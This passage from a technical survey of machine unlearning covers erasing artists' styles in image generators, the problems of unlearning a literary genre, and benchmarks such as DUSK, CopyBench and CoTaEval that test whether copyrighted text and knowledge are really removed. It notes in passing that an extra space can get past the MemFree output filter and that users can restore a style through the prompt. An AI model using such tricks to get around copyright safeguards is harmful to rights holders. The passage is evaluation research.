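NPO stopped a small model from reciting the chosen passages, and its new output mostly differed from them in style and plot. The works meant to be kept were affected much less, though the share of exact copies for those works still fell from 100% to 55% in English and from 95% to 45% in Dutch. The results combine authors whose works were all unlearned with authors who had only some unlearned. Separate figures might have shown whether an author's style survives in the books that were kept.

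### Styles and copies in image generators

Researchers have studied style removal far more thoroughly in image generators than in language models. These image generators, called diffusion models, start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by a text prompt.

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, replace a target concept with a broader *anchor* concept. To remove Van Gogh's style, they train the model to respond to "painting of olive trees in the style of Van Gogh" as it already responds to "painting of olive trees". Let $c^*$ be the prompt with the target, *c* the prompt with the anchor, and $x_t$ a picture with some noise left in it. The model $\Phi$ predicts the noise, and training minimizes

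$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert \mathrm{sg}\!\left(\Phi(x_t, c, t)\right) - \Phi(x_t, c^*, t)\rVert\,\right]$$

where $w_t$ is a weight for each step and "sg" means that training treats the anchor prediction as fixed. The idea resembles the attempt to make Llama 2 continue a sentence about Harry Potter as if it were about an unknown boy. It took about five minutes per concept.

They treated artists' styles and memorized pictures separately. For styles, they chose Van Gogh, Salvador Dalí, Claude Monet and the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and used generic paintings as the anchor. For memorized pictures, they took eight captions that often made the model produce a near copy of one training image. The anchor for each was a set of reworded captions that seldom produced the copy, and they filtered out any copies that still appeared. The average share of near copies fell from 60.1%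 to 0.3%.

After researchers removed Van Gogh's style from the image model, it could still produce *The Starry Night* when the prompt gave the painting's title, and they had to remove that painting separately. Similarly, a language model stripped of Rowling's style might still recite her first chapter. Removing Van Gogh's style also sometimes worsened paintings in the style of Monet, a side effect that removing a single picture would be less likely to have.

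### Damage to other styles

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, built a benchmark to measure such losses. They took 400 photographs of 20 kinds of object and used commercial software to render each one in 60 styles. They fine-tuned an image generator on the results, applied nine unlearning methods, and had a classifier identify the style and object in the new pictures. These are the averages for five of the methods when the target was a style:

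| Method | Target style no longer recognized | Other styles still recognized | Objects still recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% |
| EDiff | 92.4% | 73.9% | 98.9% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| Concept ablation | 60.8% | 96.0% | 92.7% |

The methods that erased the target most completely damaged other styles more. Concept ablation, from Kumari and colleagues, preserved other styles best but left the target in nearly two in five pictures.

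Methods have since improved. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that two newer methods, ACE and RECELER, removed all ten target styles from every test picture. Choosing better starting noise then raised the recognition of other styles by 1.2 points for ACE and 2.4 for RECELER, so some of the original damage to those styles was avoidable. Perfect removal may depend on the generator and on the classifier used to check the pictures. In *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026), which uses a faster generator and a classifier for real paintings, the target style still appeared in 6.4% to 31.8% of pictures on average, depending on the method, down from 87.1% before unlearning.

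Erasing one style can also damage similar ones. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) shows that after one method removed the "Cartoon" style, the image model could no longer draw properly in the "Sketch" and "Watercolor" styles and also had trouble drawing butterflies.

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, offer an explanation and a partial remedy. Inside the generator, each word of the prompt contributes a list of numbers, *v*. An earlier method, AdaVD, suppresses a style by removing the part of *v* that points in the target's direction, *t*. But the direction for Van Gogh also includes colors and brushstrokes that he shares with other painters. Upman and colleagues therefore collect the directions of *M* concepts to keep in a matrix *B*, and compute a corrected direction:

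$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{M}B^{\top}B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t$$

The correction gives less weight to features the target shares with the concepts to keep, and a smaller γ protects those concepts more strongly. When the target was Van Gogh, compared with AdaVD, a measure of unwanted change fell from 6.84 to 4.80 for Caravaggio and from 6.82 to 5.86 for Picasso, but rose slightly for Andy Warhol, from 8.36 to 8.59. The method acts while the model generates an image and leaves its weights unchanged, so it is strictly a form of suppression.

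A list of concepts to keep works best if the developer can predict which concepts will be damaged, and this seems to be harder for styles than for objects. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, removed more than 70 artists' styles and as many objects. For each, they measured the changes in eight closely related, eight moderately related and eight distant concepts. With objects, 39% of the total damage fell on close relatives and 29% on distant concepts. With styles, the split was 35% and 33%. They also replaced one layer of the model at a time with its edited version. The most important of 16 layers accounted for 72% of the effect for a celebrity, 26% for an object and 21% for a style. The effect was therefore spread across layers only slightly more for styles than for objects, and far more for both than for a celebrity.

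Researchers also disagree about what counts as damage. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) asks whether erasing Van Gogh should also erase Edvard Munch, and notes that current methods can't control this. Retraining a model without the erased style would give one possible answer. *GUDA* (2026) describes 16 models, each fine-tuned on 59 of the 60 UnlearnCanvas styles with a different style left out. The PSALM experiment lacks this kind of comparison. But even these models started from Stable Diffusion, whose training data probably already included plenty of Van Gogh from the web.

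### From pictures to prose

The image results probably overstate how well erasing a style would work for prose. UnlearnCanvas contains the same dog in 60 styles, so researchers can test for the dog and the style separately. No comparable dataset exists of one novel rewritten by 60 novelists. The benchmark's styles are also unusually easy to tell apart because software applied them. A classifier recognized them in 98% of generated pictures, but when Zhang, Fan and colleagues ran a similar check with real artists' styles, it was right only 57% of the time.

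Targets that combine a style with a subject are harder still. When the target was a combination such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh, ESD prevented 91% of the unwanted pictures. But it then drew other objects in that style correctly only 5% of the time, and the same object in other styles only 15% of the time. *Compositional Concepts Erasing* (2026) reports stronger removal with less damage on the same benchmark, so this weakness may be temporary. It matters for novelists, though, because their requests would often combine style and subject. Most people would recognize Rowling's writing by her style applied to a school for wizards.

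Users can also ask for a style without naming the artist or author. They can describe the brushstrokes to an image model, or paste two pages of a novel into a language model and ask for more. A capable language model can pick up much of the style from the prompt, even after it has unlearned the author.

### Why a genre has no natural forget set

None of the language-model experiments described so far tried to remove a literary genre, and it is unclear whether anyone has. The closest parallel is in image models. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* tested ten targets, which included Cubism and Impressionism as well as Picasso and Monet, and ACE and RECELER removed the movements as completely as the painters. It is therefore possible to suppress a broad target, at least when users ask for it by name. Getting a language model to decline requests for "a boarding-school fantasy" would be similarly easy, but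 the model could still write one for a user who described an orphan, a letter and a castle full of young witches.

To remove that ability, the developer would need a forget set, which is simple to build for particular books. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) lists ten works to forget, including *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* and *Pride and Prejudice*, and a program cuts each one into chunks of 200 tokens. Unlearning the Holmes stories this way does not target detective fiction as a genre, which the model would also have learned from thousands of other books.

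To erase boarding-school fantasy, somebody would have to decide which books belong to the genre. Jill Murphy's *The Worst Witch* (1974) and Diana Wynne Jones's *Witch Week* (1982) clearly do. Ursula K. Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea* (1968) sends its hero to a school for wizards, but only for part of the story. Lev Grossman's *The Magicians* (2009) is set at a college and written for adults. *Jane Eyre* has an orphan, cruel relatives and a harsh boarding school, but no lessons in magic. Somebody would also have to decide which reviews, parodies and works from the large amount of fan fiction to include.

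No rights holder could settle these questions, because nobody can hold the copyright in a genre. A request from Rowling could cover her own novels, but hardly Murphy's, which appeared 23 years before the first Harry Potter book. Murphy's publisher might well want her books to stay in the model so that readers looking for something similar to Harry Potter could hear about them.

If the developer used a short list of obvious cases, the model could still combine ordinary school stories, such as *Tom Brown's School Days*, with fantasy novels about wizards. To prevent that, the developer would have to add one of these parent genres to the forget set. Adding school stories would remove a large part of children's literature, and adding fantasy would remove Tolkien.

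A long list of books also changes which patterns the training suppresses. When the forget set is one novel, its names and incidents recur throughout, so training can target them. Across a thousand novels by different authors, the names and incidents vary, and the patterns that recur are mostly those of fiction in general, such as dialogue, friendships, quarrels and a secret that comes out near the end. The retain set would be full of the same patterns, so training would make the same predictions less likely on one set of books and more likely on the other. The model would probably either still write in the genre or write worse fiction of every kind.

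PSALM gives a further reason to leave genre alone. One of its scores measures how far two texts rely on stock settings, characters and plot devices, which copyright does not protect. After NPO, this score rose slightly on the passages to be forgotten. Scharrenberg and Sun suggest that the model used generic patterns once it had lost the specific ones. Those patterns were a lawful substitute for the original passage, and a developer who erased the genre would remove them too.

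## Testing whether a concept is gone and what was lost with it

A novel's text is finite, so a tester can check its wording passage by passage. No test can cover every form in which knowledge of the plot can appear, such as an answer, a summary, a translation or a new story with different names. Collateral loss is also impossible to test completely, since erasing a plot can weaken anything the model learned alongside it.

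### Why a finite test cannot settle the matter

Suppose a tester asks a treated model 300 questions about the novel and gets no correct answers. If the questions were a random sample from a complete list, this would be informative. A model that could still answer 1% of the list would miss all 300 only about one time in twenty:

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

Nobody has a complete list of questions for testing what a model still knows about a book. A person writes the questions based on what they think matters in the book, or a program generates them from excerpts, so the result doesn't extend to other kinds of questions. The list also grows quickly, because a question can depend on any pair of facts, and a novel with 200 facts has 19,900 pairs. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Erasure Illusion* that a full question set would have to cover everything a model could infer from the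 forget set, and they consider writing one as hard as unlearning itself.

A target of zero correct answers is too low. In the Harry Potter version of *MUSE*, a model fine-tuned on the novels and a fan wiki scored 59.4 out of 100 on questions about the novels, while one fine-tuned on the wiki alone scored 28.9. A treated model that scores zero therefore does worse on these questions than one that never trained on the books.

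### Testing with related texts

Most standard unlearning scores use the forget set itself. Jia and colleagues tested whether those scores hold for other texts that contain the same knowledge.

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on twelve fantasy novels and fan fiction about them, then used NPO to unlearn one novel that had come out after the model's original training. For each sentence of that novel's fan fiction, they computed Min-K%, a score that uses a text's least probable tokens to judge whether a model trained on it. The further a sentence was from the novel in the model's internal representation, the more the score suggested that the model had not unlearned it. This is weak evidence that the score is faulty, because the model had trained directly on the fan fiction and the forget set did not include it, so a measure of exposure to that text should be high.

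Their main experiment generates new sentences instead:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set.
2. Have the original model continue a sentence from the forget set.
3. Alter and rephrase the continuation several times, moving its internal representation away from the forget set. The rephrasing mixes the predictions of both models and gives more weight to the fine-tuned copy.
4. Keep the result only if it is fluent, far enough from the forget set, and clearly more probable in the fine-tuned copy than in the original model.

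The last condition is the most important because if training on a novel makes a new sentence more probable, the model has learned something from the novel that carries over to that sentence.

Jia and colleagues applied this to 18 treated models. They combined three base models, three forget sets (the novel, toxic comments, and texts on biological weapons) and two methods, NPO and RMU. RMU pushes a model's internal state toward a random direction when it reads the forget set. For each treated model they computed seven standard scores, on which higher values mean less forgetting, and compared the related sentences with the forget set:

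$$d = \frac{\text{mean score on related sentences} - \text{mean score on forget set}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

They counted a score as inconsistent if *d* was above 0.5 or below −0.5, which happened in 77 of 126 comparisons, or 61.1%. In 68 of the 77, the related sentences looked less forgotten than the forget set, so the standard test overstated the forgetting. In the other nine, the related sentences looked more forgotten. The results were clearest for the novel, where the forget set looked more forgotten in 38 of 42 comparisons, in some by more than two standard deviations.

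These gaps probably overstate how much knowledge of the novel survived. A language model tends to assign high probability to prose like its own, and the models themselves wrote the related sentences. Training on one fantasy novel also makes fantasy prose in general more probable, so some of the retained knowledge may be about the genre rather than the novel. Jia and colleagues partly address this with a topic check in which 90% of the related sentences fell into groups dominated by the target novel rather than the other eleven. A model trained without the novel would be a better control, but they omitted such comparisons as impractical.

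They also acknowledge that their method can show that a score is unreliable but cannot confirm that one is reliable, and that a faithful test of knowledge unlearning may be impossible. They say that a developer who only wants to remove exact data doesn't need the related sentences.

### DUSK: unique knowledge against shared knowledge

DUSK, a benchmark by Jeung and colleagues that separates unique from shared knowledge, includes the retrained model that *The Erasure Illusion* lacks. The researchers used GPT-4 to invent 120 professors and write 20 questions and answers about each, covering details such as birthplace, office number and favorite theorem. They then used it to turn the answers into profiles in five styles: a chronology, a feature story, an interview, a news report with the main facts first, and a list.

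The profiles make up five documents. Sixty professors appear in all five, in a different style each time. Each document also has twelve professors of its own, whose profiles appear there in all five styles, so every professor appears equally often. One document is the forget set. An ideal method would erase its twelve unique professors and its particular phrasing but keep the sixty shared professors.

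Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on all five documents and made the retrained model by fine-tuning on the other four. They tested nine methods, including gradient ascent, NPO, RMU, *task vector* and TAU. The task vector method trains the model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from its weights. TAU applies gradient ascent to the best-memorized texts before a similar subtraction. In the table, "retain training" means ordinary training on the retain set, and "retain penalty" means a penalty for changing the model's predictions on that set. All scores measure overlap with the correct text or answer, from 0 to 100.

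| Model | Wording of the forget set | Its unique knowledge | Shared knowledge | Knowledge only in the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.8 | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained | 35.5 | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 22.5 | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 26.3 | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| Gradient ascent, retain penalty | 27.1 | 24.9 | 56.2 | 57.4 |
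| NPO | 40.5 | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| NPO, retain training | 29.9 | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 |
| NPO, retain penalty | 29.7 | 30.4 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
| RMU | 44.5 | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| Task vector | 33.3 | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 |
| TAU | 12.5 | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 |

Most methods suppressed the wording before they erased the knowledge. Seven of the nine went below the retrained model on wording, but none came within 19 points of it on unique knowledge. They also separated the two sets of professors poorly. Gradient ascent removed about 60 points of unique knowledge and 48 points of shared knowledge, and TAU removed more shared knowledge than unique knowledge. NPO was the most selective, removing 41 points of unique knowledge and 25 points of shared knowledge, but it left half of the unique knowledge in place.

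The stopping rule affects these figures. Jeung and colleagues stopped training after the first full pass in which the score for knowledge found only in the retain set fell below 70. Every treated model had therefore lost at least 19 points on that score, and some had fallen to about 50. The table compares what each method had erased by the time it had done serious damage, so it can't show whether stopping earlier would have done less harm.

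They also tested whether a program could still detect that the model had trained on the forget set. On a scale where 0 matches the retrained model, RMU scored −98.6, so the forget set was still easy to recognize. The task vector method scored 193.8. A high positive score means that the model assigns the text a lower probability than text it never saw, which can reveal that somebody tried to remove it. No method came within five points of zero.

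The professors are easier to unlearn than a novel in one respect, because the facts about them are separate and mostly fit in a word or two. Even so, no method cleanly erased the unique facts.

### What different benchmarks count as success

Three benchmarks from 2024 define success differently, so the same model can pass one and fail another. Two of them are CoTaEval, from *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024), and CopyBench, from the paper *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024).

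| Benchmark | The work's wording | Facts from the work | Its events and characters in new stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MUSE* | Should go | Should go | Not tested |
| CoTaEval | Should go | Should stay | Not tested |
| CopyBench | Should go | Should stay | Should go |

Verbatim unlearning matches CoTaEval's definition. *Who's Harry Potter?* shows how much the choice matters. *MUSE* includes a simplified version of that paper's method, which changes the model's predictions as it writes and leaves out the dictionary of substitute names. The table gives the results for the novels, including newer ones from *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The last column covers questions about the fan wiki, which the model should still answer.

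| Model | Wording of the novels | Knowledge of the novels | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| 2024: retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| 2024: gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2024: NPO, retain penalty | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| 2024: simplified *Who's Harry Potter?* | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
| 2026: before unlearning | 99.7 | 47.1 | 69.1 |
| 2026: retrained | 14.4 | 30.3 | 68.7 |
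| 2026: SimNPO, retain penalty | 13.1 | 46.9 | 68.1 |
| 2026: attention smoothing, retain penalty | 5.3 | 28.6 | 62.5 |

The simplified *Who's Harry Potter?* method reduced verbatim recall to near the retrained model's level while barely changing knowledge of the content, so it fails as concept unlearning but does well as verbatim unlearning. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no copy of the original model for comparison, did even better at verbatim unlearning. It reduced verbatim recall to slightly below the retrained level, while both knowledge scores stayed within about a point of where they started. Zare Zade and colleagues treat this as incomplete unlearning because the benchmark also requires removing the knowledge. For a developer who wants to suppress only the wording, the result is close to ideal, though the average could be low even if the model still reproduces a few passages.

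Attention smoothing comes closest to the other goal. Attention is the step in which a model weighs earlier tokens to predict the next one. Zare Zade and colleagues make a "teacher" by flattening those weights in a copy of the model:

$$\text{Attention} = \text{Softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\tau\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* are numbers computed from the tokens, and $d_k$ is a fixed size. Setting τ to 1 gives the ordinary model. A larger τ makes the model attend more evenly to the preceding tokens, which hurts its recall of facts far more than its use of words such as "is" and "the". Fine-tuning then trains the original model to imitate the teacher on the forget set. This gives the original model a target of fluent but uninformed text, instead of only a penalty for the right answer.

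Smoothing reduced the model's knowledge of the novels almost to the retrained model's level, but it also lowered the model's score by about seven points on the knowledge it was meant to keep. The target was not very demanding, since only 17 points separated the untreated model from the retrained one. On the benchmark's news articles, the gap was 32 points, and smoothing closed just over half of it. The membership test could still detect the novels almost as easily as before.

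The scores depend heavily on how researchers run each method, so a ranking of methods from a single paper is weak evidence. The NPO variant in the table reduced the wording score to 17.0 in 2024. When Zare Zade and colleagues ran it, the score fell only to 54.4, but the model lost much less of the knowledge it was meant to keep.

CoTaEval measures whether a model still knows the facts in a text after the text's wording is suppressed. In its memorization test, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on CNN articles, marked some as blocked and asked the model about facts from both groups. Four unlearning methods reduced the score on the blocked articles from 40.5 to between 16.9 and 28.3, a loss of roughly 30–60%. The score on the other articles fell just as far, so the methods did not single out the blocked text.

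Blocking the wording while the model writes did much less harm. MemFree, a filter that rejects any token that would complete a blocked run of words, left the score at 36.2, but small changes such as an extra space could get past it. R-CAD looks up the blocked text and lowers the probability of the words that text would lead the model to write. The score stayed at the full 40.5 when R-CAD was inactive but fell to 5.7 when it found the relevant article. R-CAD also slowed the model to about half its normal speed.

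### Plots in new stories

CopyBench tests whether a model reuses a plot when it should invent one, which is closer to the legal concern about plots than a quiz is. Chen and colleagues took summaries of 118 copyrighted novels from CliffsNotes, a series of study guides, and used GPT-4 to extract about twenty main events from each. They then gave a model the opening of a story based on one event and told it to write an original story. A program counted how many of the novel's other events and character names appeared in the result. A separate test on 16 books checked whether models repeated the books' text word for word.

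The table shows the share of outputs over the benchmark's thresholds for Llama 3 70B, and its score on questions about the books.

| Version | Recited passages | Copied events | Copied characters | Answers about the books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
| Base model with MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% | 40.0 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 30.2 |

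MemFree nearly eliminated recitation and left everything else as it was, so a developer can stop recitation without changing what the model retains of a plot or how often it borrows from it. In the instruction-tuned version, copied events fell by more than four-fifths and the score on questions fell by about a quarter, although Meta had not tried to erase these books. A model can evidently retain a plot without using it whenever someone asks for a story. But instruction tuning doesn't always reduce copying. In one version of the smaller Llama 2 13B, copied events rose from 0.3% to 1.5%.

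These measures are rough. When human readers checked the program, they agreed with only 68% of the events it marked as present. The character test looks for exact names, so a story about a boy called Jon at Mystic Academy would pass it. The event test might still catch that story, which makes it the better check on a method that changes names.

### Where to look for the damage

General tests are the least sensitive way to measure collateral loss. In DUSK, gradient ascent cut shared knowledge roughly in half, but the average over six general benchmarks was only three points below the retrained model's. Within that average, the score on school mathematics was 12.5%, less than half the retrained model's 26.8%. A developer should report each ability separately and test knowledge close to the target most thoroughly.

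When a model unlearns a novel, the knowledge closest to what it should forget is other knowledge about the same novel. Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, wrote questions about 30 popular books and divided them by use. The model should unlearn how to rewrite or continue a book but still be able to give reviews, recommendations and basic information. For invented authors, it should forget a home address but remember the author's awards. They found that existing methods often made models forget too much, and that gradient ascent in particular caused a large drop in performance on questions about what the model should keep.

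The division for authors separates different facts, but the division for books mostly separates different uses of the same facts. A method may fail the test for books because the developer has asked it to erase and preserve the same facts.

The best baseline for collateral loss is the retrained model where one exists. For knowledge that the model should keep, call it *D*, the loss is

$$\text{loss}(D) = \text{score}_{\text{retrained}}(D) - \text{score}_{\text{treated}}(D)$$

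Comparing the treated model with the untreated one would overstate the loss caused by the method, because it would include knowledge the model would also lack if it had never been trained on the text. In DUSK, the two baselines differ by only 0.3 points on shared knowledge, but by almost four on knowledge found only in the retain set.

### Erased facts can return

A developer who receives removal requests over several years will alter the same model many times, and later changes can undo earlier ones. Schessl (2026) tested this in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* on three models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion weights, using AI Engram, an editing method that calculates a change to the weights that should remove one fact. Schessl applied it in turn to the facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that the Colosseum is in Rome and that the pancreas makes insulin, and tested the Eiffel Tower fact after each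 step.

The measure is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. The smallest model, Qwen2-0.5B, gave these results:

| Stage | Score | Equivalent probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Before any removal | 0.05 | 95% |
| Eiffel Tower fact removed | 8.91 | 0.01% |
| Colosseum fact removed too | 5.21 | 0.5% |
| Insulin fact removed too | 4.85 | 0.8% |

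The answer became almost sixty times more likely without anyone touching the fact again. But its probability was still below 1%, so someone who asked the question would rarely have seen it. In Qwen3-0.6B the score fell from 13.20 to 9.88. The recovery was less steady there, and the answer remained even less likely than in the first model. The third model, TinyLlama, had barely learned the fact in the first place and showed little change.

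The order of removal also mattered. In Qwen3-0.6B, removing the Eiffel Tower and Louvre facts in one order left the model's knowledge of the Colosseum almost intact, with a score of 0.85. The opposite order practically erased that knowledge, with a score of 6.50, even though it was not targeted for removal.

Schessl acknowledges that the experiment used six facts, one test sentence for each, one editing strength and no repeated runs, and that it did not test large models or unlearning by fine-tuning. The result is still a good reason to repeat old tests after each new removal. Existing tests of repeated unlearning can miss the problem. Zare Zade and colleagues removed invented authors in up to ten successive rounds, and attention smoothing held up much better than older methods. But they scored forgetting only on the authors removed in the latest round, so they would not have noticed if earlier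 ones had returned.

### The best case for concept unlearning

Some methods greatly reduce the targeted knowledge with moderate losses elsewhere. Zare Zade and colleagues also tried to erase a model's extensive existing knowledge of real people. With attention smoothing, a combined forgetting score rose from 36.8 to 79.6, while the score on comparable people fell from 61.4 to 55.8. The average over four general benchmarks fell from 58.0 to 54.2, with the largest drop in mathematics. An NPO variant scored slightly lower on forgetting and reduced the score on comparable people to 27.3. The forgetting score combines five measures, so it isn't the share of facts erased, but the improvement over older methods is substantial.

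Partial erasure can also be worth more than it seems. Suppose a dangerous procedure requires ten details, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. If the details are independent, it gets all ten right about 35% of the time. If unlearning reduces the rate to 30% for each detail, the chance of a complete answer becomes

$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.000006$$

or about six in a million. The real benefit would be smaller, because a user can ask repeatedly, check answers or find some of the details elsewhere. Even so, a method that leaves nearly a third of the knowledge in place could still make such a task much harder. For a private person's medical condition the calculation gives no comfort, since one correct answer does the harm.

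How much the loss matters also depends on who uses the model. A vaccine laboratory needs the advanced virology that a homework helper for children can do without. A developer could serve both by removing the knowledge only from the version for the general public. This is harder with novels, because the general public includes the readers, teachers and critics who are most likely to ask about the plot.

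A developer who chooses concept unlearning should be able to show the following:

- The purpose requires the knowledge to go. Suppressing the wording, or training the model not to use the knowledge in certain ways, would not achieve it.
- The treated model does about as badly as a suitable control on questions written by people who have not seen the forget set. These should include indirect questions, questions that combine several facts, and questions in other languages.
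- The model also fails at the task that matters, such as retelling the plot or helping with the dangerous procedure.
- The loss on neighboring subjects stays below a limit set before the test, for the worst-affected subject as well as on average.
- The results hold after later fine-tuning and after each new removal.

The test on real people partly meets the second and fourth conditions. It measures the effect on comparable people, but it has no retrained model as a control because the researchers did not know what data the original model was trained on.
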